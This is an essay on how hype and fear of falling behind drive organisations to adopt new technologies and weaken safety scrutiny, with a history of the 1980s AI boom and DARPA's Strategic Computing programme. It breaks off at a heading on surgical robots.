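# How expectations about AI drive institutions to adopt it, and what happens to safety scrutiny

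## How promises about technology shape decisions

Organisations often buy a new technology, or base their plans on it, before anyone knows how well it works or what harm it can do. They do this partly because of what people say about the technology beforehand. Since the early 1990s, sociologists of science have studied how statements about the future raise money, set targets and keep people patient with inventions that do not yet work. Economists have studied why sensible people follow one another into bad choices, and researchers on industrial accidents have studied how pressure to deliver weakens safety. These groups seldom cite each other, although they often describe the same decisions.

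In an invented but ordinary case, a manager at a mid-sized ferry company must decide whether to buy an automatic docking system, which steers a ship into its berth without the captain's hand on the controls. The maker announces that within five years every serious operator will dock this way, with fewer collisions and smaller crews. Two rival companies have already placed orders. The manager's own three-week summer trial on one ship went fairly well, except that the captain twice took back control in a crosswind. The captain wants a second trial in winter, but the board wants to know why the rivals are ahead, and the manager signs the order without a second trial.

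The maker's forecast is a promissory expectation, a public statement about what a technology will do that leads others to commit money, effort or reputation now. When trade magazines, investors and ministers take up such a forecast together, the result can be hype, a rapid collective rise in expectations beyond what the evidence supports at the time. This can happen without anyone lying. Ships may well dock themselves in ten years, but today's buyers can still be more confident than the evidence justifies.

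The board's question shows fear of falling behind, the belief that an organisation will lose its position if it waits, whatever the technology's proven value. The captain's winter trial is an example of risk scrutiny, the staff, tests, time and authority devoted to finding out whether a technology is dangerous, including the power to stop it. Nobody in the ferry company argued against scrutiny, but the trial would have taken four months, which had come to seem like a long delay.

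In *Technology hypes*, Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon (2023) distinguish hype from other talk about the future by its insistence on speed. A national vision of clean energy can remain in the background for decades, whereas people who hype a technology press their listeners to act at once, take risks and consider what they will lose by waiting.

### From promise to requirement

*Promising technology*, Harro van Lente's 1993 doctoral thesis, argued that people convert promises into requirements through a promise-requirement cycle.

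A manufacturer tells the shipping industry that ships will dock themselves. An investor and a transport ministry accept the promise and pay for development. They want something more definite than a vision, so they agree with the engineers on a target, such as berthing to within half a metre in winds of up to thirty knots by a certain year. The engineers then treat the target as a technical specification, though it began as a sales pitch. When the deadline arrives, the sponsors compare the result with the target. If the engineers have hit it, the manufacturer gains credibility and promises more. If they have missed, the manufacturer revises the promise (a later date, sheltered harbours only, a captain who stays on the bridge), the sponsors accept the revision or withdraw, and the next round begins.

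Moore's law is a successful example of this cycle. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the pace to about every two years. Chipmakers and their suppliers wrote the forecast into shared roadmaps. The forecast held for decades partly because each firm expected the others to keep to the schedule and feared falling behind.

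Promises about a technology can secure it funding and tolerance before it has been shown to work. This support is called a protected space. Inventions need it because almost everything works badly at first. But people inside the space who tolerate slow progress can come to tolerate missing safety tests too, regarding them as work for a later stage. While a ferry's docking system is tested at an empty quay, the people at risk have agreed to the experiment, but once the ferry carries passengers, the same tolerance also puts people at risk who never heard the promise.

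The cycle constrains the people who make promises as well as those who believe them. Bareis and colleagues describe "lock-ins", in which people who have made bold claims must deliver on them in public. Organisations in that position find it hard to acknowledge or share what the anthropologist Steve Rayner called uncomfortable knowledge. At the ferry company, the captain's remark about crosswinds becomes uncomfortable knowledge once the chairman tells the newspapers about the new system.

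### Looking at the future instead of into it

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, proposed studying how people use statements about the future to gather resources, coordinate work and manage uncertainty in the present. They distinguished this approach, looking at the future, from looking into it to forecast what will happen. For example, a ferry manager can only guess whether ships will dock themselves in five years, but she can find out within a day who is predicting it and what they stand to gain if she believes them.

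Their own case was xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. They studied documents going back two decades or more, held public focus groups, and interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and company scientists in Britain. In the early 1990s, new methods of gene transfer revived an idea that had fallen into disrepute. If scientists could mark pig tissue with features of the human immune system, a patient's body might accept a pig's kidney or heart. One British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. A regulator recalled that whole-organ transplants had seemed "just round the corner", with only hyperacute rejection, the immediate immune attack on a foreign organ, left to overcome. Researchers overcame it but then met further immune barriers. A prominent researcher also gave a commercial reason for the optimism, which was that a large drug company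 had a market for the medicines that suppress rejection.

Almost everyone described pig organ transplants as an early promise that ended in disappointment. Brown and Michael then asked whether stem cells, the new favourite, would go the same way. A kidney surgeon admitted that he and many colleagues had not foreseen the "long haul" on pig organs. He expected fewer obstacles with stem cells, because putting a pig kidney into a human goes against basic biology and growing human cells does not. A biotechnology researcher with a leading role at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, where scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, expected stem cells to run into "the same brick walls" and attributed the excitement to people's need for money. Both men had watched the hopes for pig organs fail, but the surgeon blamed problems specific to pig organs, while the researcher was sceptical of such promises in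 general.

Brown and Michael call their material a small fieldwork snapshot and acknowledge a weakness in it, which is that people tend to reshape their memory of what they once expected to fit what came later. The study illustrates a pattern but does not measure how common it is. The disappointment of 2003 also did not end the research. The Roslin researcher had wondered aloud whether there would ever be a second phase, but in January 2022 surgeons in Maryland gave a heart from a gene-edited pig to a patient, who lived for two months.

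### The certainty trough

The surgeon and the researcher fit a pattern that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. MacKenzie plotted people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from the work that produces knowledge about it. Engineers who ran the tests had many doubts. Officials who relied on the test figures and were loyal to the programme had few. Outsiders who opposed the programme or backed a competing technology also had many. This dip in uncertainty among a technology's users is called the certainty trough.

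People far from a technology's development tend to be more confident in it because they hear less about its problems. A control engineer remembers the runs that failed, the sensor that somebody swapped the night before, and the argument over which results to throw out. The test report gives only an average and a footnote, the brochure leaves out the footnote, and the board paper rounds the average up. Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied physicists at work, described this effect as "distance lends enchantment." Commitment adds to the effect, since a manager who has recommended the purchase has her own reasons not to revisit the footnote.

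"Users" here means the people who rely on the knowledge to make decisions, which may exclude the people who operate the machine. The ferry captain uses the docking system every day and sees firsthand how it performs. It is the manager, who will never touch the system, who is at the bottom of the trough, where people perceive the least uncertainty.

The best-informed doubts about a technology's risks belong to engineers and operators who have no say over its purchase. The loudest doubts come from people the buyer can dismiss as biased, such as a rival supplier or a union whose members will lose their jobs. The people who sign the contract are the most confident in the technology.

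Brown and Michael add two corrections. First, scientists who need investors speak to them with a confidence they lack in the laboratory, so buyers cannot expect to hear their doubts simply by asking them. Second, the trough narrows as setbacks accumulate, until few believers remain. By then the people who made the promise have often moved on. Founders gain when the share price climbs early, while investors, patients and public bodies usually bear the consequences if the technology later fails. Brown and Michael see few limits on exaggeration in such a market.

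### Why organisations copy one another

A manager can make a strong case for buying a technology by telling the board that rivals have already ordered it. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the American sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, explains why this works. Organisations in the same field grow alike partly because laws and powerful customers force them to, and partly because their staff share professional training. They also copy organisations that look successful when their own evidence is weak, which the paper calls mimetic isomorphism. DiMaggio and Powell predicted that the less an organisation understood which methods produce which results, the more it would copy others. Consulting firms and staff who change employers help spread the copied practices.

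Copying other firms also protects managers from blame. In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein built a model in which managers follow the herd to protect their reputations. A manager whose purchase fails is easier to excuse if the leading firms bought the same thing, whereas one who was alone in refusing, and was wrong, has to explain her decision.

Copying can mislead a whole industry even when everybody reasons well and nobody cares about reputation. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In an information cascade, people who decide later rationally ignore their own evidence and copy earlier decisions.

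Suppose the docking system is bad, but nobody knows it. Ferry companies A, B, C and so on decide in turn whether to buy it. Each runs a private trial, which gives the right answer two times in three. Each also sees whether the companies before it bought the system, but not their trial results. Before any trial, the companies consider the system equally likely to be good or bad, and a company would gain as much from buying a good system as it would lose from buying a bad one.

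Company A has only its own trial to go on, so it follows the result. The system is bad, so there is a 1/3 chance that the trial misleads A into buying it. Company B can infer A's result from its decision. If B's own trial agrees, B makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and B tosses a coin. Company C may then see that both companies bought the system, that neither did, or that only one did.

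| A and B | Probability when the system is bad | What C does |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy | 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9 | Buys, whatever its own trial showed |
| Both refuse | 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9 | Refuses, whatever its own trial showed |
| One buys, one refuses | 2/9 | Follows its own trial, as A did |

In the first row, C may buy even if its own trial fails. A and B would both buy with probability 5/9 if the system were good and 2/9 if it were bad, so their purchases make the odds 5 to 2 that it is good. A failed trial halves those odds to 5 to 4, which is still better than even. C therefore buys, and is right to do so given what it knows.

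When A and B disagree, their decisions cancel out, and C and D start afresh in their places. The companies can end up buying the bad system one after another without end, with probability x, in two ways. Either the first pair sets this off, with probability 2/9, or the first pair splits, also with probability 2/9, and the next pair faces the same chance x. So x = 2/9 + (2/9)x, which gives x = 2/7, about 29%. Repeated splits quickly become unlikely, and five in a row happen about once in 1,800 times. If the system is good, the companies end up refusing it one after another with the same probability of 2/7. The model has no bias towards novelty, but hype can enter at the start by tilting the first decisions towards buying.

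Copying is sensible for any single company, because a company late in the queue is wrong 29% of the time, while one that trusted only its own trial would be wrong 33% of the time. But the industry as a whole does worse than it could. If 21 companies had pooled their trials and followed the majority, they would have bought a bad system less than 6% of the time.

The companies do not pool their trial results, so their doubts stay private. Company D sees three purchases but learns nothing from the third, since C would have bought whatever its own trial showed. The odds that the product is good remain 5 to 2 after three purchases and after thirty. Suppose thirty more companies join a cascade of this kind, and about twenty of them have trials that go badly. All twenty still buy. An outsider who counts customers sees overwhelming approval, but it rests on one good trial and perhaps a coin toss.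 If A bought for a reason unrelated to evidence, such as a launch discount, and B does not know it, even that much support is missing. Because early purchases can sway later buyers, suppliers have good reason to court a famous first customer.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a laboratory in 1997 with coloured balls and urns. Each participant privately saw a ball that indicated the correct urn two times in three. A cascade formed in about three quarters of the rounds where earlier choices made one possible. In later experiments with longer queues, cascades often broke and then formed again in the right direction, because people give their own evidence more weight than the model allows. The model also leaves out what buyers learn after the purchase. If A's ship hits the quay and the newspapers report it, C can learn from the accident as well as from A's order.

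The cascade's great weakness, as Bikhchandani and his colleagues stressed, is that it rests on so little evidence that a little more can end it. If one failed trial is published, even one no more reliable than any company's private trial, the odds fall from 5:2 to 5:4. The next company whose own trial fails then faces odds of 5:8 and refuses. Its decision now depends on its own trial, so other companies can learn from it. A shared incident register can therefore do more than a hundred careful buyers who keep their findings to themselves.

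### How scrutiny shrinks, and how it grows

Safety scrutiny can weaken without anyone deciding against it, simply because attention moves elsewhere. William Ocasio argued in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997) that what a firm does depends on which issues hold its decision-makers' limited attention. The ferry board meets for two hours. Before the rivals' orders, it discussed whether the system could cope with a crosswind. Afterwards it discussed the delivery date, and the safety officer kept her budget but lost her twenty minutes on the agenda. Speculative worries can displace more ordinary ones in the same way that speculative hopes can. Bareis and colleagues cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who feared that debates about nanotechnology's distant prospects would draw ethical attention away from more pressing matters.

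Production pressure is pressure from deadlines, costs or rivals that wears down safety margins in small steps. The classic study is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), on the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the booster's maker, had designed the joint on the assumption that hot gas would not damage the seals at all. When boosters came back with damaged seals, the engineers analysed the damage, found grounds to believe that a margin remained, and cleared the next flight. Each clearance made that much damage normal, so slightly worse damage looked like a small step, even though it was a large departure from the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's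 engineers advised against flying in such cold. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules before the Challenger disaster, rather than knowingly breaking them to keep to a schedule. If she is right, replacing the managers would not have fixed the problem. The schedule came from a promise-requirement cycle, since NASA had won the money for the shuttle by promising cheap and frequent flights.

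Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the general pattern in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured daily work as moving within a space bounded by financial failure, an unbearable workload and the loss of safe operation. Managers push the work away from the first boundary, and workers, sensibly saving effort, push it away from the second. Both pressures move it towards the third, whose exact position nobody can see. Layers of protection hide this drift, because a lapse in one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. People responsible for the ship's design, the harbour and the timetable had each made choices that suited their own part of the work, and none of them could see how the choices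 combined.

Lost attention and production pressure leave different evidence in past decisions. When attention was lost, a question is missing from the minutes, whereas under production pressure somebody asked the question but the answer grew more lenient each year.

Promises can also increase scrutiny. Once others have accepted a promise, its makers are obliged to deliver, and people who have paid for something definite can ask to see it. A bold promise also draws in critics who would have ignored a modest one. In Britain, hype about xenotransplantation brought scrutiny forward. With a company announcing trials for 1996, the government appointed an advisory group on the ethics of the field, and in 1997 it set up a national regulatory authority, before any surgeon in the country had put a transgenic pig's organ into a patient.

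The early enthusiasm also shaped that scrutiny. The regulator whom Brown and Michael interviewed explained that the committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist because everybody had expected whole organs. No member would have been trained to judge work on animal cells for the brain, a use that the enthusiasm had pushed aside. Overseers can adopt enthusiasts' expectations about a technology even while restraining the enthusiasts.

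Technologies that excite nobody can also go unnoticed. James Fleck, Juliet Webster and Robin Williams observed in 1990 that industrial robots had dominated debate about automation. Programmable logic controllers, which run factory machinery, arguably changed more but got far less attention. So a lack of scrutiny does not by itself show that hype was involved.

Hype does not always lead to purchases. In two fields of nanotechnology, flexible electronics and drug delivery, large, vague promises were powerful in policy debates but left firms reluctant to invest, because nobody had spelled out who would want which products. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* describes the result as a waiting game. Similarly, if every ferry company likes the idea of automatic docking but no one can say which ships or harbours it suits, it is sensible for each company to let another go first. Fear of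 falling behind seems to require a definite product and a visible rival, both of which the ferry manager had.

### The hype cycle and the business of hype

Many managers already picture expectations about technology as a curve called the hype cycle, which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, drew in 1995. After a trigger, expectations of a new technology rise sharply to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb gradually to a "plateau of productivity", where mainstream buyers adopt it. Gartner publishes many of these charts, with technologies marked as dots along the curve.

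The hype cycle curve is a poor description of what happens to technologies. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the records did not match the model. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and found that the patterns varied a great deal. How well a field survived disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels, from the single project to the whole field, supported or undermined one another. Three cases are enough to show that one curve does not fit every technology, though too few to establish a general law. Arie Rip, who worked with van Lente on the early theory, called the hype cycle a folk theory, meaning a plausible story that draws its strength from being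 widely known.

Brown and Michael found that the reasoning behind such curves is circular. People take high hopes as a sign that a technology is young, then explain the high hopes by its youth. The curve also always shows a recovery, though a technology can fail for good. A manager who expects a trough may therefore mistake a run of accidents for the dip before the plateau. Pierre-Benoît Joly, a French scholar of innovation, objected that the chart makes disillusionment look like a natural stage, for which nobody has to answer.

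Pollock and Williams (2026) take a more favourable view in *After Hype*, arguing that hype has become an organised business that filters claims as well as spreading them. In the chapter *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* they contrast "hype in the wild", the bold, unchecked promises of charismatic entrepreneurs, with "tamed hype", which has developed alongside the wild kind since the dotcom crash without replacing it. Analysts now question suppliers in formal briefings, make them justify their projections, and sort products into categories and rank them. The hype cycle began as one such filter. Fenn meant it to warn buyers against adopting too early, though she warned as firmly against moving too late. Over time, Pollock and Williams write, the emphasis moved from caution towards timing. Gartner's clients learned to class themselves as aggressive, moderate or conservative, and to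 think of a purchase as an investor would. Dozens of analysts, sometimes hundreds, debate where to place technologies on the curve and defend their judgements to colleagues who ask for evidence.

If that is right, the ferry manager has better help than her predecessor had in 1999. But suppliers hire specialists to coach them on presenting promises to the analysts, and the analyst firms make their money from the same excitement they are assessing. Pollock and Williams write that the effect on buyers' decisions has not yet been shown empirically.

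The filter is also limited because it addresses the buyer's financial risk. Gartner tells clients that its hype cycles will help them separate hype from "the real drivers of a technology's commercial promise" and reduce the risk of their technology investments. A docking system can reach the plateau of productivity without anyone having checked whether it can crush a deckhand against the quay. Even a market that checks promises more strictly may leave others to deal with the danger to passengers.

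### Five questions for each case

The theory's hypotheses can be tested only against records of decisions. Answering the same five questions for each decision makes the records comparable, whether the buyer is the Pentagon in the 1980s or a private company in 2026.

1. Who made the promise, and what did they gain if others believed it? It matters whether the promise was specific enough for somebody to hold its makers to it.
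2. Who feared falling behind, and behind whom? A named rival with a signed contract is better evidence of this fear than general talk of a race.
3. What evidence did the decision rest on? The deciders may have had tests of their own, the seller's figures, or only the knowledge that others had bought.
4. How much scrutiny did the risks receive? Staff, tests and time all count, and so does whether anybody had the power to stop the project and ever used it.
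5. What brought scrutiny back, if anything did? An accident, a published test, a lawsuit, a regulator or a shortage of money can each do it, and they differ greatly in how many people come to harm first.

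## The AI boom of the 1980s and the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry told an international conference in Tokyo that it would spend ten years developing a "fifth generation" of computers. Earlier generations had differed in their parts, from vacuum tubes to dense silicon chips, but all mainly did calculations. The new machines would use many processors at once to draw conclusions from large stores of facts, and people would speak or write to them in ordinary language. The planners also wanted machine translation, because language put Japan at a disadvantage in dealing with Western countries.

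Work on Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982. Colin Garvey, a historian of the project, calls it the first large national AI programme free of both military influence and corporate profit motives. It was open and international, and the ministry planned no commercial products. Many American computer experts nevertheless presented it as a threat to their country's lead in computing and in the world economy. Governments across the developed world believed them and funded their own AI projects. People later remembered the Fifth Generation as a failure, and it did miss several of its technical aims after the ministry had spent roughly $400 million. But the idea that Japan had lost a commercial race comes more from the American account of the project than from the Japanese one.

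The best-known warning was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that Japan was about to take a commanding lead in artificial intelligence, an American invention. Feigenbaum told a U.S. House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing" and recommended DARPA, the Pentagon's long-range research agency, as one institution that could respond.

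He also stood to gain if Congress agreed. Roland and Shiman (2002) record in *Strategic Computing* that DARPA had long funded his research. He had co-founded Teknowledge, which sold expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), and he owned a significant block of stock in IntelliCorp. Both companies later won contracts under DARPA's new programme, initially worth about $1.8 million and $1.3 million respectively. These interests do not show that he doubted what he said.

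The DARPA officials who asked Congress to fund Strategic Computing were less worried about Japan than Congress was. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, visited Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind in AI and on the wrong technical path. Cooper later admitted that DARPA had "trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies" because the argument worked. A senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee had scolded him for seeming indifferent to the threat, pointed to what Japan had done to the American car industry, and urged him to spend substantially more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year.

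The fear had a basis in the semiconductor industry, where Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade. The Office of Technology Assessment (1985) told Congress in *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* that two Japanese companies had introduced new supercomputers, and that half of the integrated circuits in the American company Cray's then-current machines came from Japan. This was good evidence about chips, but weak evidence about whether anyone could build a machine that reasoned.

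### Three promises to Congress

Kahn wanted to fund better chips, computers that ran many processors in parallel, and AI software, and he trusted that useful applications would follow. He thought it pointless to name them in advance, and compared the demand to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find. Cooper thought Congress would never fund such an open-ended plan, and wanted products and dates. While Kahn was in hospital in 1983, Cooper had a newly hired colleague, Lynn Conway, lead a rewrite of the plan. Kahn found the result "inflammatory", but agreed to supply its milestones on condition that no author's name appeared on the plan.

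DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) offered each armed service its own application. The Army would get an autonomous vehicle to scout ahead of troops, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to advise an airman in the cockpit, and the Navy a battle management system to help commanders plan. DARPA also chose these three because they would "pull" the research along by demanding more than existing technology could deliver.

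The vehicle was to drive up to 50 kilometres across country at speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, inspect a target and report back. DARPA's planners estimated that its expert system would need about 6,500 rules and would have to apply 7,000 rules a second, while existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. They estimated that its vision system would need a computer that could fit on board and run at least 10 billion instructions a second, while ordinary machines of the day ran 30 to 40 million. An idea meant to win over Congress had become a specification for engineers, as in van Lente's promise-requirement cycle.

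AI researchers supplied many of the forecasts behind the programme's target dates. Clinton Kelly, who ran the vehicle project, thought their estimates for computer vision were too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and they and Kelly settled on a schedule that he thought was too easy and they thought was too hard.

DARPA planned to spend about $600 million over five years, starting with $50 million in 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. Of that first $295 million, it planned to spend $48 million, about a sixth, on the three applications it had used to win support for the programme. More than half would go to chips, computer designs and AI software, and over a quarter to shared facilities. Roland and Shiman put DARPA's actual extra spending on computer research between 1983 and 1993 at $1 billion. Congress cut defence research funding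 in late 1985, and a new deficit law then forced further cuts. Kahn's successor never received the budget he had expected when he accepted the job.

DARPA commissioned their history, argued with them over who would control the findings, and withdrew its funding before they had finished. They never got full access to the agency's files, though former staff gave them papers they had stored in attics and garages.

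### From milestones to demonstrations

In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle. The company mounted a large fibreglass box full of computers on an eight-wheeled chassis. DARPA then added a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first scheduled one, possibly to have something to show at congressional budget hearings. The vehicle followed a paved road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, slower than walking pace. DARPA said this was a hundred times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle.

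Each later demonstration required higher speeds or harder roads, and the engineers found the work far more difficult than expected. The vision system's performance varied from day to day. Glare from low autumn sun on polished pebbles in the tarmac caused errors, as did tree shadows, repair patches and dirt that heavy vehicles had tracked onto the road. Researchers at the University of Maryland wrote a road-finding program, but its output sometimes showed the road folding back under itself. They replaced it with one that worked only on flat ground. A third program handled hills but failed on curves, and a fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

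University researchers were supposed to try out risky new software on the vehicle, but the engineers had little time for the researchers' experiments. They ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration. They also avoided unproven methods, because a public failure would have embarrassed the whole programme. Cooper had expected the application to advance research, but Roland and Shiman conclude that it stifled research instead.

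In the summer of 1987 the vehicle drove across open country on a route its own software had chosen, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks, which no autonomous vehicle had done before. That November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on the road, reached a top speed of 20, and steered round plastic bins. A review panel arrived the next day. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University complained that the project was "too much demo-driven". He was not neutral, because his university was developing a cheaper vehicle of its own, but other researchers had been making the same complaint for two years. DARPA dropped the milestones and in April 1988 cancelled the project, whose first phase had cost over $13 million. The Army had never asked for the vehicle and did not miss it, and one officer pointed out that it would make an easy target because it was large, slow and white.

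The other two applications had customers who wanted them. The Air Force took over much of the work on the pilot's associate, and its contractors, McDonnell and Lockheed, paid half the cost because they hoped the experience would help them win the contract for the next fighter. The Good Science Project, which studies research funding, reports that in a simulated flight in March 1988 the system took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes of work. Its separate expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers found a way to reconcile the advice, but the system was never used in operational aircraft.

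The Navy did better. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, developers installed a planning system in a room near the operations centre and gave it the same data the staff used. They isolated it so that a mistake could not affect real ships. Experienced officers used it, reported problems, and got an improved version back. By 1987 it took 90 minutes to do some tasks that had previously taken 15 hours. This test bed was a practical form of risk scrutiny, and it existed because the people who would rely on the system had helped to pay for it and wanted it to work.

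### Expert systems in business

All three applications depended on expert systems, and so did the commercial boom. To build one, a programmer interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor or an engineer, and wrote down the specialist's judgement as hundreds or thousands of rules of the form "if this is the case, then conclude that". The program then linked the rules to reach an answer about a new case. Feigenbaum had worked on early systems for chemistry and medicine. The commercial showpiece was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. It checked customers' orders and worked out which parts each computer needed, and the company estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year.

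Other large companies set up AI departments, and investors funded dozens of new suppliers. Buyers expected XCON's success to carry over to their own problems, but often it did not. Configuring computers suited rule-based programs because the rules were known, a right answer existed, and mistakes were usually minor, such as a missing cable. Even so, XCON needed heavy upkeep. By the late 1980s it had more than 6,000 rules, and its maintainers expected to change about half of them every year as new products came out. In fields where specialists disagreed or relied on common sense, the programs failed abruptly when a case fell outside their rules.

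The market for specialised AI hardware collapsed too. Many expert systems ran on expensive computers designed for LISP, the main programming language of AI research, and by 1987 ordinary workstations had become as fast. Customers also wanted software that worked with the rest of their systems. General Motors, an investor in Teknowledge, insisted on programs in the more common language C, but Teknowledge's second DARPA contract did not let it spend the money on converting its main product. DARPA had hoped that Teknowledge or IntelliCorp would produce a general-purpose expert system that anyone could fill with their own rules. Neither did, and both went back mostly to consulting and custom work.

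Some expert systems survived. In 1994 the US Department of Commerce put the world market for AI systems at about $900 million. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led Teknowledge's research, wrote that expert systems had a secure place in industry, but admitted that they had no hope of producing anything like general human intelligence. Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI, was harsher, writing that to true experts the programs were little more than "sophisticated reminding lists".

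### The case against relying on the machines

In 1981 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory started an electronic discussion group about computers and nuclear war. It grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which Severo Ornstein and colleagues set up in 1983. Ornstein, a computer engineer who had helped build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, published a critique of Strategic Computing in the winter of 1984 to 1985 with the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman.

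The dispute centred on a problem that DARPA had described in its own plan. In a then-recent conflict, a computer-controlled radar was tracking aircraft that approached in groups of four and split off in different directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost them all. The fix was simple, but nobody in the field could program it, and even a crash effort at home took several days. DARPA concluded that the armed forces needed more intelligent machines that could adapt to events their designers had not foreseen.

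Ornstein, Smith and Suchman drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that an AI program also contains only what its makers thought to put into it, so it too may act wrongly in a situation they did not anticipate, and that nobody can test it under the wartime conditions it is meant for. They therefore opposed letting such systems make decisions where a mistake could be devastating. A defender of DARPA could reply that the old radar had the same weakness, that exhausted crews make mistakes too, and that a more flexible program might fail less often. This is a fair argument for using AI to help people but a weaker one for replacing them, because it assumes the flexibility that DARPA was still hoping to create. The record of expert systems, which broke down outside their rules, favours the critics.

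Smith went further in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program is correct, meaning that it does what its specification requires. But the people who write a specification work from a model, a simplified description of the part of the world that concerns them. No proof can show that they left out nothing important, so somebody has to check that by looking at the world.

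His main example was an American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, which in October 1960 reported a large Soviet missile attack. Officers doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon. Its designers had not considered the moon, so even a flawless proof that the software met their specification would not have prevented the false alarm. Smith did not object to engineers using models, but he worried about computers acting on them directly, because a model can leave out something like the moon while the resulting action, in this case a counter-attack on cities, has real effects.

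These arguments had almost no effect on the programme. Researchers across the field accepted DARPA funding, including many who doubted the agency's forecasts. According to Roland and Shiman, the critics' opposition raised the programme's standing in the Pentagon. Public concern had focused on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which many people confused with Strategic Computing. That concern faded as the two programmes diverged.

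Dissent from inside the defence establishment had no more effect. DARPA and the Pentagon had asked the Defense Science Board, an advisory body, to study military uses. Two of its members disagreed with the generally favourable report. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software development for IBM's System/360 computers, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready for them. Robert Everett, president of the defence research organisation MITRE, thought the military needed to understand its problems better before it bought more computing power. The board reported in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money.

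### Why the boom ended

Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, cut AI funding after he took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987. He believed that AI had not found any unifying principles, and that expert systems, where they worked, did so through clever programming for narrow tasks. Brooks and Everett had also said that AI was not ripe, but Schwartz controlled the budget. On his first trip to the west coast, he had contractors come one by one to a hotel dining hall and justify their funding in fifteen minutes or less. He told Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to expect no further support for their general-purpose tools.

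He made the cuts when the LISP market was collapsing, investors were losing patience and Congress was squeezing the defence budget. The period of low funding and low confidence that followed is known as the AI winter. Disappointment with the systems had led to cuts where criticism had not. But the disappointed buyers and sponsors were asking whether the systems were worth the money, whereas Smith had asked how anyone would know that a system was safe to rely on. Once sponsors stopped paying for a system, they no longer needed an answer to Smith's question.

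Captain Sheila Banks and Major Carl Lizza, the Air Force's chief engineer and programme manager on the pilot's associate, published an assessment in 1991, eight years after DARPA announced the project. In passages quoted by the Good Science Project, they reported a lack of techniques for checking whether such a system was correct and fit for use, and said this was "quickly becoming a program issue".

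Strategic Computing did produce lasting results. DARPA had started its chip-making service, MOSIS, before the programme and then partly funded it through the programme. MOSIS let students and researchers submit chip designs electronically and receive working chips within weeks. Speech recognition systems reached the plan's target of recognising 10,000 words in continuous speech from any speaker. Funding for parallel computers contributed to the government's high-performance computing programme of the 1990s.

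The most celebrated result was DART, a DARPA-funded program for planning troop and equipment movements. American planners used it from late 1990, as forces gathered in the Persian Gulf to confront Iraq. It could handle up to 50,000 vehicles, cargo loads and people at a time, and it cut planning time from weeks to hours. DARPA later stated that DART alone had more than repaid the agency's thirty years of spending on AI. DARPA had an interest in making that claim, which depends on how one values time saved in a war, but few people dispute that DART was useful. It was also the kind of system that the critics had least reason to fear, because planners could inspect a schedule and change it before anything moved.

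The Gulf War also revived interest in robot vehicles. In 1991 DARPA began new projects for unmanned ground vehicles, this time with the Army sharing the cost, and in 1992 it planned another series of demonstrations. Critics in the 1980s had asked who would write the rules for when such a vehicle should fire, and how it would recognise women and children in its path, but DARPA had cancelled the first vehicle before anyone had to answer.

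## Surgical robots and competition between hospitals

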